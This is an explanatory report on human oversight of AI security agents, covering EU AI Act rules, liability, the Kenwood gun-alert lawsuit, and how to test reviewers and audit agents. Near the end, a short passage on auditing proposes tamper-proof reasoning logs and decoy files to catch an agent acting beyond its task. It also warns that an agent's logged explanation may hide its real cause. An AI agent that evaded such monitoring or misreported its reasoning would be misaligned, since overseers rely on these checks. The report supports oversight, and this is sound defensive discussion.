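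The same reviewer increases total harm when approving spoken warnings but greatly reduces it when approving police calls. Even the tired reviewer, who dismisses 40% of the real incidents, prevents about nine-tenths of the total harm that would result from sending police to every alert.

The answer also depends on what share of alerts are real. With these values and the attentive reviewer, the system should issue a spoken warning without waiting for approval if more than about one alert in 280 is real. It is better to wait for approval before calling armed police unless more than about 40% of alerts are real.

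A site could also call the police immediately and let the reviewer cancel the call while officers are on their way. If a canceled call counts as 50 units, the total is about 101,500, which is worse than waiting for approval. The two options are about equal if waiting loses half the benefit, as it might in a shooting. But this holds only if every cancellation reaches the officers, which didn't happen at Kenwood. If one in ten fails, the total rises to about 191,000.

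A school would put a far higher value on stopping a gunman. If a prompt police response prevented 100,000 units of harm, requiring approval first would still be better as long as fewer than about 6% of alerts were real, or fewer than about 2% if waiting lost half of the benefit. The share of real alerts in Baltimore County is probably below both thresholds.

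## What does the law require of the reviewer, and who is liable?

Few laws specify how a reviewer must check an alert. Most put duties on the company that sells the software or the organization that uses it. The most detailed rules on human oversight are in the EU's AI Act, but they don't apply until December 2027. Until then, Europeans rely mainly on data-protection law. Americans rely mainly on general consumer law and the courts.

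### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 27, 2026. The developer can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organization that uses it) to implement, or do both.

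As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits well enough to notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt the system "in a safe state". For an agent that controls doors, a safe state presumably has to be one in which people can still get out.

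Some of these are easy to check, such as whether a building has a stop button. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to check, and it may not help much. In one of the face-matching experiments, people followed the displayed labels even though they had been told not to. A deployer could teach reviewers about automation bias in a half-hour course, and they could still make the same mistakes.

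The power to override the system also depends on the reviewer's job. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A guard who can cancel alerts but has to justify every cancellation to a manager has little authority. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that oversight cannot solve every problem because it depends on what the person knows and is allowed to do.

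Nobody has settled how an inspector would test compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight actually works. A checklist would confirm that the reviewer has a screen, a manual and a cancel button, but it would take an experiment to measure how many wrong alerts the reviewer cancels.

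### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from their faces or other bodily traits without their active involvement. The deployer may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

They can come from different organizations, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A shop with a single guard on duty could therefore pair the guard with a reviewer at a remote monitoring center.

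Read literally, the ban on "any action" would stop an agent from responding to a face match by playing a spoken warning or refusing entry, even though both can be reasonable immediate responses to other alerts. The rule also protects people only from wrong matches. Since both reviewers have to agree, either one can prevent action on a correct match by dismissing it.

The New Zealand supermarkets adopted a similar double check for their trial, but staff still approached the wrong person in at least nine cases. A European store that skipped the second check would be breaking the law, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering the violation.

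Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption can cover officials who are able to arrest or deport someone. A practical argument for it is that an officer alone on the street can question the person directly. That argument is much weaker for a search of recorded video at the station.

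### Which security systems are high-risk?

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in *Annex III* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The entries most relevant to physical security are remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, monitoring and evaluating workers, and dispatching emergency services, including police.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system's purpose is on the list. A vendor can claim an exemption for software that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the reviewer's role can help show this, but software that profiles people cannot be exempt. The draft also treats linked components as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the list by splitting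 an agent into harmless-looking modules.

The examples are more useful than the definitions. Most of the examples in the table come from two European Commission web pages, *Biometrics* and *Law Enforcement*.

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wall cameras in a metro station identify passers-by | Yes | The passengers take no active part |
| Software identifies a suspected burglar from private CCTV | Yes | The suspect takes no active part |
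| A face scanner admits staff to an office or power plant | No | They present themselves to the scanner |
| A camera at a stadium entrance checks faces against a blacklist | No | Fans step up to the camera to get in |
| Software detects weapons or gunshots | No | It detects objects or sounds and doesn't identify people |
| Cameras follow someone by the color of their clothes | No | Clothing isn't biometric data |
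| Cameras judge whether a concert crowd is turning aggressive | Yes | This counts as emotion recognition |

Face verification at a door is therefore outside Article 14, and so is a scanner that compares a face with a whole list of authorized staff. That seems reasonable for an employee who registered, expects the check and can call reception if it fails. It is less reasonable for the stadium, because a fan who looks like someone on the blacklist will be turned away, and standing in front of the camera doesn't make the match more accurate.

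The draft isn't quite consistent about this. A border gate that compares a traveler with their passport photo is doing verification, but if it also checks the face against a criminal database, the draft calls it remote identification, even though the traveler stepped up to the gate just as the fan did. The difference may be that the traveler knows about the passport check but not the database check. However, the draft says elsewhere that just informing people doesn't count as active involvement.

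Emotion recognition is also hard to distinguish from posture detection. A police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" is high-risk because it infers anger, but software that detects a fighting stance or raised arms is among the examples that fall outside the high-risk police uses. A vendor could probably describe the same fight detector either way.

An agent that calls the police is the hardest to classify. The European Commission's *Essential Services* counts software as high-risk if it automatically triggers the dispatch of emergency services to a wildfire, or if it only helps a call-taker judge how urgent a call is. None of its examples is a private alarm. A vendor could argue that its agent only reports an incident, as any member of the public might, and that the police decide whether to come. The counterargument is that the agent's call starts the response, and that the wildfire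 example covers systems that support staff without replacing them.

If the vendor's argument succeeds, the Act would require two people to confirm a face match before a shop asks someone to leave, but would not require anyone to confirm a gun alert before the software calls armed police. The Commission singles out remote identification because errors can be discriminatory and because people who feel watched may avoid protests and meetings. Those are good reasons for strict rules on face recognition, but they don't explain why a gun alert should need less checking.

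A use can be on the list and still be illegal. The Act already bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing an imminent attack. Street operations like those in London would have to fit one of these exceptions if they took place in the EU.

The classification could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) is a draft for consultation. It states that it isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

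### Why the duties don't apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The deadline is now December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission's copy of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of them are in Article 14.

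The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so a standard on oversight would give vendors definite requirements to build to. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

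### Rules that already apply

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Police work falls under a separate directive.

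A spoken warning to leave a parking lot probably isn't significant enough to count, but barring someone from the only supermarket in town might be. If it is, it matters whether a person was really involved in the decision. Under European regulators' guidance, a token check isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every alert would fail that test, and the decisions would still legally be automated.

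The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a face match could itself be the decision if guards nearly always act on it. Staff in the New Zealand trial declined to confirm 31% of alerts, which would be decent evidence that they were making their own decisions. This would be harder to show at a site where reviewers confirmed 99.9% of alerts, although the software there might simply be very accurate.

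The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, provided that people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including face templates used to identify people. The EU may also amend its own rules. According to White & Case, a separate set of changes to the GDPR was still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

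The French law that permitted the video experiments in Cannes and Paris took a simpler approach. It banned face recognition, required people to stay in control of the system, and prohibited basing any individual decision or prosecution solely on the software's alerts. The police could still ignore an alert, and officers in Cannes left nearly a third of theirs unreviewed. The experiment expired in March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, the Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds, and the government then proposed a new trial in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

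The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees acted on them by following customers, searching them, accusing them publicly or calling the police. It also alleged that Rite Aid had used poor-quality images, hadn't tested the system's accuracy and hadn't trained staff properly to deal with false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

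Rite Aid had people in the loop, because no match affected a customer unless an employee acted on it. The FTC treated these employees' lack of preparation as part of the problem. The ban no longer matters much to Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025, and it never bound other retailers. They can still read the complaint as a list of what the FTC considered unfair.

### Who answers for the agent?

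When an AI agent causes harm, the company that deployed it will probably be liable. The lawyers who spoke to Security Management base this on agency law, which governs cases where one party acts on another's behalf. If a guard employed by a warehouse wrongly detains a driver, the driver can sue the warehouse. Brandon Reilly of Manatt argues that courts can assess an AI agent's actions in much the same way, by asking what the company authorized, what it knew, and what the person dealing with the agent reasonably believed.

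Their main precedent is a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to honor a refund that its customer service chatbot had promised against the airline's policy. The airline had reportedly argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case shows how poorly that argument can be received. However, it offers little guidance on an arrest, because it was a small claim about a refund and the tribunal decided it on the ground that Air Canada had negligently given out wrong information.

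An employer usually has to pay for a human employee's carelessness, but a court can't easily ask whether software was careless. It is more likely to ask whether the company was careless in choosing the software, setting its limits or staffing the review. Brian Allen, the technology governance adviser, similarly says that a company without policies or good practice is "probably negligent".

On this view, a human reviewer doesn't relieve the company of liability. If the reviewer is an employee, the company is generally liable for the reviewer's mistakes too. If the reviewer works for the vendor, the injured person may be able to sue both companies, and their contract may determine which one ultimately pays.

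### What the Kenwood students claim

The lawsuit over the false gun alert at Kenwood High School could test some of these ideas. The four students filed it on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, they are suing the vendor, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

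The students are suing Omnilert for negligence in providing its gun-detection service, alleging that the company's own reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. The case will test whether vendors have to pay for such mistakes, according to Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*. Omnilert's obvious defense is that the school system's reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes and that others are responsible for what happened afterwards. The students can answer that a company selling gun alerts to schools should expect someone to act on an image after the alert has been cancelled. The inspector general's finding that a user could zoom in and lose sight of the cancellation would support their argument.

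The students accuse school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures. Their complaint goes further, alleging that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). That seems overstated, because the district had a rule that only the safety office should contact the police about an alert. The milder accusation is better supported if "adequate" procedures include making sure that principals know the rule, since the district couldn't produce attendance logs for its training.

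The claim against the police is that they stopped and searched the students unlawfully. County police have defended the response as proportionate to the information they had. That defense seems weaker for the three friends, because the alert concerned one student's hand. The Lawyers' Committee argues that officers need reasonable suspicion about each person they stop, and that standing near someone flagged by an alert isn't enough.

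The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. If the court grants the order, one American county would have a binding oversight rule for gun detectors, which the EU's draft guidance leaves off the high-risk list.

### Do these rules protect people or excuse companies?

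Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Such rules assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. If people mostly can't, the rule makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safer, and an agency can keep using a flawed system because a human signs off on the results. Green would instead require the agency to show, before using a system, that the system is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

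How far Green's objection applies to security depends on the error. It fits face matching well, since passport officers got fewer than half of their candidate lists right and people in the laboratory made accurate software less accurate. It fits gun alerts less well, because the school system's reviewers at Kenwood were right and a rule that removed them would have made things worse. The objection is strongest against a law that accepts a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. The Commission's draft avoids one version of that mistake, because a vendor can't get its product off the high-risk list by adding a reviewer. But an inspector who used a checklist to check compliance with Article 14 would still be accepting a reviewer's presence as proof of safety.

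In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

Some security cases have focused on the responsibility of the people involved. The evaluator of the New Zealand trial attributed all nine wrongful approaches to the human process rather than the software. In Reno, Jason Killinger's case went ahead against the arresting officer personally, and the city became a possible defendant only later. The Kenwood lawsuit names the principal, but also the company, the county and the school board.

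The usual reply to both critics is that somebody has to answer for the decision. A person who has been thrown out of a shop or handcuffed can ask a named human to explain the decision, and can appeal it, but cannot question a similarity score. This is a good argument even if reviewers catch few errors, because it concerns what happens after a mistake. The law gives it some support through the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions and the AI Act's right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

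The reply works only if the affected person can find out who decided and on what evidence. A customer whom a guard asks to leave may never learn that software picked them out, or that a reviewer in another city confirmed the match. The reply also depends on holding the right person responsible. A reviewer who had five seconds and a blurred picture can explain why they clicked "confirm", but the manager who set the staffing and the threshold should have to answer for how little time the reviewer had.

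## How can human oversight be designed and tested?

The approval rate, the share of the AI's proposals that reviewers accept, is the easiest figure to collect about human oversight, but it doesn't measure how careful the reviewers are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects those 50, while a careless one who rejects 50 at random catches only two or three of them. Both have an approval rate of 95%. To tell them apart, a site needs to test reviewers on some alerts whose correct answer it already knows.

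### Seeding the queue with known answers

In seeded testing, a supervisor mixes test alerts into the reviewer's ordinary queue. Some show a real or staged incident, and others show something harmless that the software might flag. The reviewer doesn't know which alerts are tests. The supervisor counts how many of the test incidents the reviewer confirms and how many of the harmless test alerts the reviewer cancels.

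Both counts are needed because a reviewer who confirms every alert gets a perfect score on the true ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight for a similar reason. The theory separates a person's skill at spotting errors from their readiness to report them.

The test also has to include enough alerts. If a reviewer confirms 36 of 40 true test alerts, the score is 90%, but the reviewer's real rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. A supervisor would need several months of results before concluding that one guard is better than another.

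Airports have tested screeners for years with threat image projection. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a randomly chosen passenger's bag. Once the screener marks the threat or clears the bag, the software reveals the test and shows whether the screener caught the threat. It also records the result and how long the decision took. The tests let screeners see threats more often and give them feedback they almost never get from real threats.

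*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 642,035 of these test images, which 1,482 screeners at a European airport had judged over two years. Screeners at the checkpoint missed 13% of the projected threats. No control room seems to have published comparable data on its guards.

Real threats are probably harder to spot than the projected ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from an airport where the average detection rate was 88%. The screeners found 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of images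 with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find but are still useful for comparing screeners.

Many European airports take screeners off the job when their detection rate falls below a minimum, until they have retrained and passed a test. A security company could apply the same rule to its alert reviewers, but it should also measure their false alarms. The airport data in Latscha and colleagues' study included hits but not false alarms, so a screener could have improved their score by flagging more bags. In alert review, flagging more means sending more guards or police to innocent people.

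In control rooms, a reviewer who sees a gunman might also assume the alert is a test, a problem that airports mostly avoid. If a site has one real incident a month and its supervisor adds two true test alerts a week, about nine in ten alerts that look genuine will be tests. Reviewers should therefore have to judge each alert before the system reveals whether it was a test, as at the airport. If they confirm a test alert, the system must stop it before it reaches anyone else. In a setup like Baltimore County's, where 15 people received the Kenwood alert, test alerts should go only to the reviewers.

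The most informative test of human oversight of an AI agent is to show reviewers an alert with a wrong description. For example, the clip shows a man with an umbrella, but the agent's summary reports a rifle. If reviewers cancel the alert when they see only the clip but confirm it when they also see the summary, the summary is misleading them. This test becomes more important as the software improves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught fewer of an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

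### Checking what the AI didn't show anyone

Seeded alerts test the reviewer, but they can't reveal what the software missed. To find those misses, someone has to check alerts that the AI closed by itself and footage that never raised an alert. Random checks, the obvious method, find very little.

At the hypothetical site used earlier, the software examines 10,000 events a day and misses one real incident every ten days, or about one per 98,000 unflagged events. A reviewer who checked 500 unflagged events a week, at 45 seconds each, would spend more than six hours a week and find a missed incident roughly once every four years.

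Checking alerts that the AI closed is more productive than checking unflagged footage. Suppose an agent at this site closes 190 alerts a day and one in 2,000 is real, which means it wrongly closes one every ten or eleven days. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes a day checking 20 closed alerts would find a wrongly closed one about every 100 days. That makes the time about 50 times as productive as time spent on unflagged footage.

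An agent may be closing real incidents even if a sample of its closed alerts contains none. If a reviewer checks 300 closed alerts and finds no real incidents, the true share could still be as high as 1%, since a sample of that size would then contain none about 5% of the time. One percent of 190 alerts a day is 1.9, which is the number of real incidents the detector flags, so the agent could be closing all of them while the manager's report shows no errors.

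Staged incidents give an answer much sooner than random checks. If testers try to enter the building 60 times and the system raises an alert each time, the manager can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of entries of that kind. The result may not apply to other kinds of entry. Testers tend to use the doors they know about, but a real burglar may come over the roof. Random checks are still worth a few minutes a day because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to stage. Managers can also check whether the system raised an alert for each theft or case of damage that staff report.

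### What a reviewer needs

A poor score on these tests shows that the review has a problem but doesn't identify it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight requires a person to have four things, which can help narrow down the problem: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For a guard, this means that the cancel button stops the call, and that the guard can see enough to know when to press it, is alert enough to do so, and wants to prevent harm.

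The argument is philosophical, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough. But it separates failures that need different remedies. The reviewers at Kenwood knew there was no gun, but their cancellation didn't stop the principal from reporting one. They lacked causal power, so more training in recognizing guns would not have helped. A supervisor can also retest reviewers on the clips they got wrong, without time pressure, the morning after a test. If they now get them right, the likely cause was haste or fatigue. Otherwise, they need better pictures, more context or more skill.

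Intentions are harder to test, but some job rules distort them. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may stop overriding it. To keep reasons on record, a site could ask guards for one line after every decision, including approvals. Giving guards a choice that has no effect may also weaken their sense of responsibility. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

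*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe. That is the right standard in principle, but serious harms at one building are too rare to show whether oversight is working, so the site has to use test scores instead. The most demanding goal the paper describes is for the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. A site can test this by comparing results on the same clips from the software alone, reviewers who don't see the software's verdict, and reviewers who do.

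### Design choices and the evidence for them

Airport screeners miss more when images come quickly, so a site may want to cap how quickly alerts reach a guard. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez of screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it was stable when images came more slowly. This threshold doesn't apply to alert review, because a screener needs about four seconds for a bag and a guard may need 45 for a clip. A site would have to find its own limit by comparing test scores in busy and quiet hours. It would also need a second reviewer for the alerts above the cap, or nobody would check them.

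**Shift length and rotation.** European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, followed by at least ten minutes of something else. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no clear evidence behind that limit, and in their simulation screeners performed as well over 60 minutes without breaks as with them. In the 2023 study, screeners worked longer sessions at an operating airport for four months. The 22 screeners allowed to work for up to an hour detected 85.5% of projected threats, and a control group of 19 who kept to about 20 minutes detected 85.7%. However, the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. Detection fell over time only when images came quickly.

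For guards who watch clips continuously, rotating every 30 to 40 minutes seems reasonable, but we don't know whether it helps guards who answer occasional alerts. Both airport field studies suggest that who does the job matters more. In the 2023 study, differences between individual screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload and the other measured conditions combined. Sites could use seeded tests to choose reviewers, but training also matters. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that screeners need both initial and recurrent training to keep their detection high.

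Where screeners work has a small effect on how many threats they miss. Latscha and colleagues found that the same screeners missed about 9% fewer threats in a quiet remote room than beside the passengers, perhaps because they were away from the noise or the pressure of the queue. A guard who reviews alerts at a reception desk while signing in visitors probably faces both noise and pressure.

Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output only after the person has formed a view, because people who see the output first tend to notice whatever supports it. They also report that people like a system less when it makes them think first. In the face-matching experiments, answering first didn't stop people from wrongly overruling the software afterwards, so the benefit may be modest. People can also infer the software's verdict from a clip's presence in the queue. A site could disguise the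 verdict by mixing in the random checks, so that perhaps a third of the clips come from closed alerts and unflagged footage.

**A second reviewer.** Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly accepts 5% of false alerts, and the site sends someone only if both accept. Then:

share of false alerts both accept = (share the first accepts) × (share of those the second also accepts)

If two reviewers each accept 5% of false alerts and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.25% of them. A site with 200 false alerts a day would then make one needless dispatch every two days, instead of ten a day with a single reviewer.

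But both reviewers look at the same picture. Suppose 5% of false alerts are very convincing, and each reviewer accepts 60% of those and about 2% of the rest. Each reviewer still accepts about 5% of false alerts overall, but about 1.8% are accepted by both, seven times as many as if their errors were independent. This is because an umbrella that looks like a rifle to one reviewer is likely to look like one to the other. If both also see the AI's label "rifle", both become more likely to accept the alert.

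People may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In simulated chemical plants, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one study the two together checked no more than one person did. These pairs worked at the same time, so reviewers who work one after the other might behave differently, especially if neither knows whether there is another check.

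A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they have different evidence, such as footage from another camera or the badge records, and have not seen the first reviewer's answer. The site can test for shared errors by sending both reviewers the same 400 false test alerts. If their errors are independent, about one alert will be accepted by both. In the example with convincing alerts, the number would be about seven. The European two-person rule for face matches requires separate checks, but this does not prevent both people from making the same mistake.

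Requiring a second check also means missing more real incidents. If each reviewer independently dismisses 5% of true alerts, requiring both to confirm an alert leaves almost 10% of true alerts unanswered. For a possible gun, it may be better to phone the site when the reviewers disagree than to cancel the alert.

Each type of alert needs a written default that states what the system does if nobody answers and how long it waits first. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can take away a person's power to intervene. If reviewers usually need 45 seconds to decide, a 30-second window for canceling a police call gives them little control. Testers can check the default by sending an alert at 3 a.m., having the reviewer ignore it, and observing what the system does.

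**Cancellations should go through one channel.** The evidence for this comes mainly from the Kenwood case, but it is persuasive. Everyone who receives an alert should open the same live record, not a copy of the picture. When a reviewer cancels an alert, the word "canceled" should cover the picture itself, so that zooming in can't hide it. Police dispatchers should be able to see the record or phone the person who made the decision. Once a month, a supervisor can cancel a test alert and ask every recipient what they saw and when. The test should include the police only by prior arrangement.

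### Auditing rules and logs

In an article for ASIS International, Tidwell proposes that people check an agent's rules and reasoning instead of its individual decisions. Agents would record their reasoning for important actions in a log that nobody can alter. He would also plant decoys, such as fake design files, that no legitimate task requires. If an agent opened one, people would know that something had gone wrong. He gives no test results.

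An audit of this kind can find errors that people miss when they review alerts one at a time. For example, a rule might let the agent close loading bay alarms between 6 and 8 a.m., and deliveries might later move to the afternoon. Each closed alarm would look routine, but a monthly report would show the agent closing alarms when no trucks come. An auditor might also notice that the agent plays twice as many warnings to people at one entrance as at another. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and treat it as an addition to real-time oversight, since unfair treatment of a group often shows up only across many decisions.

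The audit comes late, though. If the agent closes 20 alarms a day under the outdated rule and the auditor checks once a month, it may have closed 600 before anyone notices. That delay is tolerable for propped-open doors but not for police calls. The auditor should also compare the agent's written explanations in the logs with the video, because an explanation may sound sensible without giving the real cause of what the agent did.

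The work suits an analyst more than a typical guard. Jordan Hill of HiveWatch, also writing for ASIS International, describes staff who set the limits of the agent's authority and look for gaps in its coverage. They would have to understand base rates and notice when alerts fall because the agent is missing more incidents. A small site may have nobody who can do this. A manager can test the auditor by adding a bad rule to a copy of the agent's settings, providing a month of the logs the agent would have produced under that rule, and timing how long the auditor takes to spot it.

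### An allocation for one office building

This example uses an invented office building with 600 workers, a staffed lobby by day and one unarmed guard at night. A remote monitoring center reviews alerts. The agent can see the cameras and door records and operate the systems listed below. In the table, "human approval" means human in the loop and "human decision" means AI in the loop.

| Action | Who decides | Reason | Test |
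|---|---|---|---|
| Save footage around an alarm | AI alone | Staff can delete it later | Look for the footage after each staged break-in |
| Open a repair ticket | AI alone | A mistake wastes an hour | Count visits where the technician finds no fault |
| Close a daytime "door held open" alarm at the loading bay | AI alone, during delivery hours | It is nearly always a delivery | Check ten closed alarms a day and stage some entries |
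| Play a warning in the locked loading bay at night | AI alone | A later warning may be useless | Use badge and work records to count warnings to people who belonged there |
| Send the building's guard | AI alone | The guard is unarmed and nearby | Time the response and record what the guard finds |
| Lock the street doors against entry | AI alone, with immediate review | Delay could let an attacker in | In a drill, cut the power and network and have everyone leave without a badge |
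| Close a forced-door alarm at night | Human approval | A burglar may be inside | Seed true and false alarms, some with wrong AI summaries |
| Change a badge or door schedule | Human approval | The error repeats at every badge read | Submit some wrong requests and compare permissions with the staff list |
| Call the police about an alert | Human approval | Officers may confront an innocent person | Seed alerts, and trace a canceled one to every recipient |
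| Ban someone from the building | Human decision | The reasons depend on context, and the person may appeal | Have a second manager judge the same file without seeing the first decision |
| Change an alert threshold | Human decision | Fewer false alerts may mean more misses | Repeat the same staged entries before and after |

Two of these choices are debatable. Sending the guard automatically will cause some unnecessary trips, and a guard who keeps finding nothing may start responding more slowly, so response times matter as much as what the guard finds. Locking the street doors could trap someone outside with an attacker, so the remote reviewer has to check immediately and be able to reopen them.

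If the reviewer doesn't respond to a proposed police call within a minute, the proposal goes to a second reviewer and to the guard's phone. The agent never places the call by itself, but anyone in the building can still phone the police.

This checking is manageable. If the building gets 60 alerts a day and the agent closes 45, the remote reviewers handle the other 15. Adding ten of the alerts the agent closed and two test alerts brings their total to 27, or about 20 minutes of work a day at 45 seconds each. Staging five break-ins a month would take more effort but would produce 60 results in a year.

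SecurityInfoWatch's *AI and Machine Learning in Security* recommends starting with one narrow use, measuring accuracy and workload, and adjusting the settings before expanding. The building manager could begin with the loading bay alarms and write down beforehand what results would justify giving the agent more autonomy. For example, the manager might let the agent close forced-door alarms at night if it keeps the alarms from 60 staged break-ins open and closes enough false alarms to be worth the trouble.

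The manager also needs a rule for withdrawing that right. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger them. For this building, a cautious rule would be to return to human approval and restart the count of 60 whenever the agent closes an alarm for a real break-in or the supplier replaces the model.
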